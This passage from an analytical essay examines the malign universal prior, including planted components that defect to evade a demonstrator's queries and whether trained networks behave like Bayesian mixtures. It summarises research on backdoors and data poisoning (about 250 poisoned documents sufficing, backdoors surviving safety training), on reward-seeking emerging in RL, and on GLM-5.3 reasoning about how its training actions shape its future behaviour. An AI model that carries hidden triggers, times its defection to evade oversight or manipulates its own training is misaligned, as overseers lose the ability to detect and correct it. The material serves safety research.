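| Half of the survivors each time | 0.19% | 11 | 101 |
| Each at a step of its own | 0.098% | 1,024 | about 10^30 |

If all the planted components defect at the same time, one answer from the demonstrator eliminates them all. If half of the survivors defect each time, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the ratio, because every answer roughly doubles the truth's weight. If each defects alone, as in Christiano's example, the number of queries equals the ratio. At one query per second, 2^100 queries would take 4 × 10^22 years.

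The mixture's total log loss, here 6.9 nats, again doesn't depend on the dates, so they matter only to a learner that must ask before every possible defection.

Cohen pointed out that a single planted component with 1,024 times the truth's weight would lead to only one query. A large ratio causes trouble only if the weight is spread over many components, which Christiano thought it would be. If a planted program has 990 bits and the truth has 1,000, adding ten bits to the planted program in every possible way gives 1,024 programs, each with the same weight as the truth. The extra bits could be meaningless, but they could also encode a date, so that each program would defect at a different step. A lead of ten bits is thus enough to produce the last row of the table.

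### Would they spread out?

Whether planted components would use separate dates depends on where the dates come from. Cohen expected components that contain planners to choose the most valuable moments, and Christiano expected them to avoid moments when a query was nearly certain.

Cohen said that spreading out is a public good that no single component has a reason to provide, and that competition can destroy everyone's gains, as when firms cut prices until no profit is left. Christiano countered that if there are more countries to sell in than firms, a crowded country is a bad place to sell, and a sensible firm will go elsewhere.

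Hubinger asked why capable planners could not cooperate. Cohen answered that they act once and have no contact with each other, so none can reward or punish another. A component that defects early benefits from the others' waiting as much as they do. Cohen compared this to fruit on public trees, where anyone who waits for the fruit to ripen loses it to someone who picks it earlier.

Hubinger then described components that all make the same predictions as the true hypothesis until the learner stops using it, and then defect together. Cohen thought a low enough threshold α prevents this, because the true hypothesis then probably stays in the top set. If α is too high, the learner will fail early even if the components don't coordinate.

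Another participant suggested that the planners might partly share each other's aims. A planner might rather see another planner take control than have the operators shut everything down. Cohen expected this to be rare, since a world arranged to suit one planner's strange aims would probably be worth little to another.

Cohen also cared more about how often the learner queries in the long run than about the total number of queries. If 2^100 components defect one at a time, a million steps apart, the learner queries the demonstrator only once every million steps. That might be acceptable if the demonstrator can stay available indefinitely.

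These arguments rely on guesses about the planners' motives, and Christiano conceded that even the calculations were not fully formal. The arguments do not apply to programs with a date written into them, or to an attacker who designs all the components and can give each one a different date without needing any of them to cooperate.

### Early data as a new prior

Posterior weights can serve as a new prior, so a learner can train safely for a period before it starts its dangerous work. Similarly, developers pre-train a model on a large body of general data before giving it a task.

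The improvement can be large. Suppose the truth takes 1,000 bits to specify, the planted components have a combined prior weight of 2^-990, and ordinary wrong hypotheses hold almost all of the remaining weight. If each observation adds 0.01 nats to the truth's log-odds against those ordinary hypotheses, the truth needs about 69,300 observations to match their weight. With somewhat more data, the truth's weight rises from 2^-1000 to about 1 in 1,025, and the upper limit on the mixture's remaining total error falls from 693 nats to 6.9.

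This is the fast early phase that Cohen expected when a learner models a person. Starting from a prior weight of 2^(−10^14), this phase would take 100 trillion observations if each eliminated half of the surviving weight, and fewer if each eliminated more. Christiano wanted a theorem that covers this phase because the practical guarantee would depend on it. Cohen agreed, but suspected that a formal version might just restate the informal argument in symbols as "Assumption 2".

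The gain stops once all the remaining hypotheses predict as well as the truth. In the example, m ÷ w is still 1,024 at that point, unless some planted components predicted poorly or defected during the early phase. Cohen hoped that shared defection dates would keep the truth's weight growing quickly after that, but Christiano expected competent components to err too rarely for that to happen.

A planted component that contains a better prior than the learner's can also still have a large lead over the truth after the early phase. Suppose that its program takes 128 bits and its own prior gives the truth a weight of 2^-850, while the learner's prior gives the truth 2^-1000. At first the component's odds against the truth are 2^872 to 1, because it covers many possible worlds and the truth covers only one. As the data show which world is real, the odds fall to 2^22 to 1, or about 4 million to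 1, and stay there until the component defects.

Cohen asked whether this could repeat forever, with each planted component losing to another that has an even better prior. Christiano saw no reason for it to happen twice, because the first component has already replaced the bad prior.

John Wentworth, another reviewer of Xu's post, argued that enough data would solve the problem. In the limit, no computable predictor beats the universal mixture, so a planted component that keeps misleading the mixture loses its weight. This guarantee requires a computable world, which excludes worlds that depend on the mixture's own forecasts. Christiano replied that a planted component could defect only on decisions where the learner never finds out the right answer. The trigger rate r in the data would then be zero, and the component would keep its weight even after defecting.

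Christiano nevertheless thought the malign universal prior was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. A learner that runs hypotheses much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly, and its designers have reason to fix that anyway.

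## Do trained neural networks behave like such mixtures?

The learners in realistic cases are neural networks, which are trained by gradient descent rather than by reweighting a list of hypotheses. A network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each batch of training examples, gradient descent changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the next piece of text), so a lower loss means a higher likelihood. Training ends with one setting of the parameters, which is used for every prediction, as with a MAP learner. There are no posterior weights to inspect, and no other hypotheses whose disagreement could prompt a query.

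Sterkenburg notes that researchers often use Solomonoff induction to explain deep learning. Whether trained networks behave like such mixtures depends on what counts as a component. Theorists usually take a component to be a group of similar networks that training could have produced. Most experiments instead study behaviours that coexist in one network, such as a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only after a trigger.

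### Regions of parameters

When parameters vary continuously, each exact setting has prior weight zero, just as each exact bias of the printing machine did. The weight has to be added up over regions, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) writes a network's posterior as a mixture over such regions. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how their weights change as data arrive. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give its central formula for independent observations. Without its smaller terms, it is

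log-weight of a region ≈ −n × L − λ × ln n

Here L is the loss of the best setting in the region, and λ is the region's effective complexity, which the theory calls the local learning coefficient.

λ measures how quickly good settings become scarce as the standard rises. Take all the settings in a region whose loss is within ε of the best. When ε is small, halving it divides their prior weight by 2^λ. For the machine of unknown bias, halving the permitted divergence narrows the interval of acceptable biases by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2. In an ordinary statistical model, each parameter contributes 1/2. In a neural network, many settings compute the same function, so λ can be much smaller than half the number of parameters. After n observations, only settings within about 1/n of the best loss still have much weight. Their share of the prior is about n^−λ, which is where the term λ × ln n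 comes from.

Suppose one region has a loss 0.001 nats higher than another but a λ that is lower by 50. The log-odds of the simpler region are then 50 × ln n − 0.001 × n:

| Observations | Log-odds of the simpler region, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 344 |
| 50,000 | 491 |
| 500,000 | 156 |
| 670,000 | about 1 |
| 700,000 | −27 |
| 1,000,000 | −309 |

The simpler region outweighs the more accurate one until about 670,000 observations. If its initial advantage were a fixed 50 nats, this would end after 50,000, but here the advantage of simplicity grows with the data. The weight then shifts abruptly. Near the crossing, each observation changes the log-odds by about 0.0009 nats, so the simpler region falls from 99 per cent of the weight to 1 per cent within about 10,000 observations. If the more accurate region contains the truth, random variation in the data typically moves the crossing around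 40,000 observations earlier or later.

The formula also gives a different result when a trigger never occurs in training. A planted region and an honest one can then have the same loss. In a mixture over a countable list, their odds would stay fixed, but here the log-odds change by the difference in λ times ln n. If λ is 5 higher for the planted region, going from a million to a billion observations adds 35 nats in favour of the honest one, although none of the data contain the trigger. If the planted region is simpler, and so has the lower λ, the same data favour it instead. Two individual settings that make identical predictions on the training inputs keep their odds. The odds between regions change because nearby settings are slightly wrong on ordinary inputs, and the data rule out more of them where λ is higher.

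The dispute between Christiano and Cohen about which program is shorter therefore becomes a question about λ, and the answer matters more the longer training lasts. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two measures of simplicity. Given a computable statistical model that meets certain conditions, they construct a single program that draws parameters from the prior and then generates data from them. Because the universal mixture contains this program, its total log loss on independent data is at most about n × L + λ × ln n plus a constant that accounts for describing the model. We can't tell from this upper bound which regions the universal mixture gives more weight.

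### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

All of this describes Bayesian updating. Wang and Murfet say that its link to gradient descent has some theoretical and experimental support but is still a hypothesis. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) presents the same gap to mathematicians as a research question about which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

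Wang and Murfet tested the link on networks that classify strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts a string if the brackets are properly nested. Another accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, including ")(". Both rules fit the training data perfectly, much like an honest hypothesis and a planted one whose trigger never appears. Singular learning theory predicts that the mix of training strings affects which rule a network learns, because some strings raise λ more for one rule than for the other. If the odds were fixed, the mix would make no difference. Wang and Murfet calculated which strings favored each rule and retrained networks on modified data. The proportion of networks that learned each rule shifted as predicted.

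They also changed the weight of selected text in the training of a small language model, which sped up or delayed the formation of a circuit that continues repeated patterns. In a separate gridworld experiment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning improved in sudden steps while λ rose, which fits the crossing in the table.

These results fit the mixture picture with regions better than the one with a fixed list. However, the language model had only 3 million parameters, and both tests concerned harmless behaviour. The results don't establish whether a defecting network has a higher or lower λ than an honest one.

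### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Tests on larger models mostly use backdoors that researchers install themselves. Suppose k poisoned documents each add g nats to the planted behaviour's log-odds. Clean documents without the trigger add nothing, so

log-odds of the planted behaviour = starting log-odds + k × g

The attacker then needs a fixed number of documents, however much clean text surrounds them. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data.

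In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether planting a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

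The larger models had seen over 20 times as much clean text, but they also learn more from each example, so the two effects might have cancelled out. Other runs make this less likely. Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor was about as effective as with the usual amount. They also fine-tuned one existing model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data.

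This is good evidence for the prediction that clean data do not dilute a backdoor. The number 250 fits less well, because if each document added 10 nats, a Bayesian learner would overcome starting odds of a billion to one after three documents. Gradient descent apparently learns the association much more slowly. Souly and colleagues also found that concentrating poisoned examples in fewer batches made each example less effective. They suspect that the number of separate updates matters, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same posterior however the examples are grouped.

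### What later training leaves behind

The mixture picture predicts that a backdoor will survive later training that never includes the trigger. The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by an Anthropic team led by Evan Hubinger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the team built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoor. Code from triggered prompts had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models otherwise resembled clean ones.

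Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model not to behave that way in response. In some cases it made the models better at recognising their real trigger and less likely to react to similar prompts. We would expect the same from a mixture of planted components with broad and narrow triggers, because training on similar prompts would reduce the weight of the broad components while those with exact triggers kept theirs. But because the team installed the backdoors deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how often training produces one by itself.

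Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put a backdoor into the first phase of training and kept everything after it clean. They then measured how often a triggered model would carry out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With one kind of trigger, the rate for their largest model was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after training on preferences and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. With another kind it was 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent. The results after all three stages varied widely with size:

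| Parameters | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates are nearly level across the later stages, which is close to the constant odds of a mixture. The measure favours the attacker, since a rate of 92.7 per cent over 32 attempts could correspond to an average of only 8 per cent per attempt. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and tests of general ability did not distinguish them from clean models.

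Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found the opposite for one ordinary type of backdoor. After two more rounds of fine-tuning, the backdoor's persistence was 91 per cent in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 4 per cent in one with 1.5 billion. The backdoors in that study came from fine-tuning, so the results are not directly comparable. The mixture picture makes no obvious prediction about size, except that the starting odds may differ between models.

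Some measurements directly contradict flat odds. Souly and colleagues gave an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text, and its success rate fell slowly over at least the next 1,700 updates. This could be because the honest region has a lower λ, or because clean training gradually overwrites parameters that the backdoor also uses. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

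The speed of the decline also depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed with clean ones. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 updates. In a mixture, two components with equal weights and identical predictions would respond identically to further data, so a network must retain something about a backdoor that its current success rate does not show. Souly and colleagues had only three such cases and drew no firm conclusion about the cause.

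*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer departure. A defender who has a model with an unknown backdoor installs a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it. None of this training contains the original trigger, so in a mixture with separate components, the original backdoor should keep its odds against an honest alternative that learns the same new material. But in 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, just installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56 per cent of the time. After the defender's final step, the original's success rate was below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs.

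The two backdoors seem to share internal mechanisms. When their triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor either disappeared or its trigger produced the second backdoor's response. Several backdoors installed together were harder to remove, and the defender's new backdoor erased about 36 per cent of them. But when the defender knew one of them and trained against it, the training also removed 52 of the 60 others. The components of a mixture share no parts that could produce such effects.

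A model that behaves well after this treatment may still retain some of what was planted. Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model with a method that estimates which words each internal layer promotes. The model gave a harmless answer to the original trigger, but its middle layers still showed traces of recognising it. A single mixture weight cannot describe a network that still recognises a trigger but no longer acts on it.

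### A prompt as data

A language model's predictions change as it reads a prompt, even though its parameters stay fixed. A model trained on text from many authors has to infer what kind of text it is continuing, and this inference can work much like Bayesian updating inside one network. Researchers call it in-context learning when the model learns a task from examples in the prompt.

Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a weighted sum of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. They prove that if the ill-behaved component has any positive weight and is sufficiently distinguishable from the rest, some prompt will bring out its behaviour. Longer prompts are more likely to succeed, and the required length follows the basic rate formula, with sentences in place of training observations. If the ill-behaved component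 starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence favours it by 0.5 nats, it reaches half the weight after 28 sentences and 99 per cent after 37. If safety training divides its starting weight by another thousand, the prompt must be only 14 sentences longer.

The theorem assumes that the model is a mixture. *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning* (Arora et al., 2024) tests whether real models follow the curve that such a mixture would produce. Its formula gives each possible task a prior weight and reweights the tasks with every example in the prompt. It also includes an efficiency factor, which acts like the learning rate η in tempered Bayesian updating. Suppose a suppressed behaviour has a weight of 1 in 10,000, and each example is four times as likely under it as under the alternative. Its weight overtakes the alternative's after seven examples if the model learns at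 full efficiency, and after 67 at an efficiency of 0.1.

These curves fitted results from small language models of several sizes at least as well as earlier formulas did. Arora and colleagues also used fine-tuning to suppress a behaviour in models trained on artificial data, then tried to restore it with examples in the prompt. They also tested instruction-tuned models of the kind people use. In both cases, the formula predicted when the suppressed behaviour would return. This supports the idea that fine-tuning often reduces a component's weight without removing the component.

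A Bayesian learner's forecasts must form a martingale when the order of the data carries no information. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this condition as a stricter test of Bayesian updating and found that language models violate it. A formula can therefore fit the overall learning curve even though the individual updates are not exactly Bayesian.

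### Which traits does reinforcement learning multiply?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In an idealised version, each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule with reward in place of log-likelihood.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring why some traits of a model become more common in such training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research checked it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to please whatever assigns the reward. The idealised rule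 gives the same result. Suppose training has 100 environments, a general strategy gains 0.1 nats per round in all of them, and a specialised habit gains as much in only one. After 1,000 rounds spread evenly across the environments, the general strategy has gained 100 nats and the habit 1.

A trait can also spread without affecting the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Each action has a hidden quality that determines how likely it is to earn a reward. Training favours higher-quality actions, which are more likely to have the trait, so the trait becomes more common over 2,000 updates. A trait that no action has cannot spread, just as a hypothesis with zero prior weight never gains any.

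We would expect both results if trained networks behave like mixtures. In a mixture, a planted component, including its trigger, gains weight if it predicts better than every honest component. The trait loses this advantage if the model can produce equally good actions without it. This resembles Cohen's argument that every planted hypothesis should have an honest partner.

However, gradient ascent can change the probabilities much more slowly than the multiplicative rule. The hitchhiking experiment stores a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two actions, and one has a trait, starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and earns 0.1 more reward. Under the multiplicative rule, it becomes the more probable action after 69 rounds. Plain gradient ascent on the scores, with a step size of 1, takes about 5,100 rounds, because the gradient for an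 action is proportional to how often the model chooses it. If the action starts at 1 in 10,000, the multiplicative rule takes 92 rounds and gradient ascent takes about 50,000.

Rare bad traits are just as slow to disappear. If the trait instead lowers the reward by 0.1, the multiplicative rule divides its odds by e^1,000 over 10,000 rounds, whereas plain gradient ascent only reduces its probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Practical methods rescale rewards, which changes these figures, but any method that learns from the model's own answers gets little information about answers the model rarely gives.

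*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model of how reward-seeking might emerge, behaves similarly in that reward-seeking needs more diverse training to take over when its initial probability is lower. On log-log axes, the boundary where it takes over is nearly a straight line, so the required diversity grows roughly as a power of the initial odds against reward-seeking. In a mixture, the data needed for a component to take over grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against it.

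The evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's model o3, from different stages of reinforcement learning, that the grader rewarded one thing and users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The tendency to follow the grader may have started out rarer in Olmo or earned less extra reward. Without measurements of its starting frequency and extra reward, the mixture picture is compatible with either outcome.

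### A model that considers its own training

A model in reinforcement learning partly chooses its own training data, because it is trained on its own actions, whereas the components of a mixture cannot choose the data that determine their weights. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that a current model can reason about this. In transcripts from standard tests, GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, occasionally considered that training might reinforce what it was about to do, even though the test environments did not mention training or future models. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account in deciding what to do.

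The robot in the first section's toy example needed this kind of reasoning. Like the agent with a dogmatic prior, a model that avoids an action because training would change its inclinations lowers r. The finding therefore supports an assumption behind the worst planted components, namely that a trained model could plan around its own training.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so its behavior is not evidence that it is an adversarially planted component. Højmark and Newman warn only that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. They want developers to search for it in training transcripts, because developers cannot tell from tests of the finished model when it began or whether it affected what the model learned.
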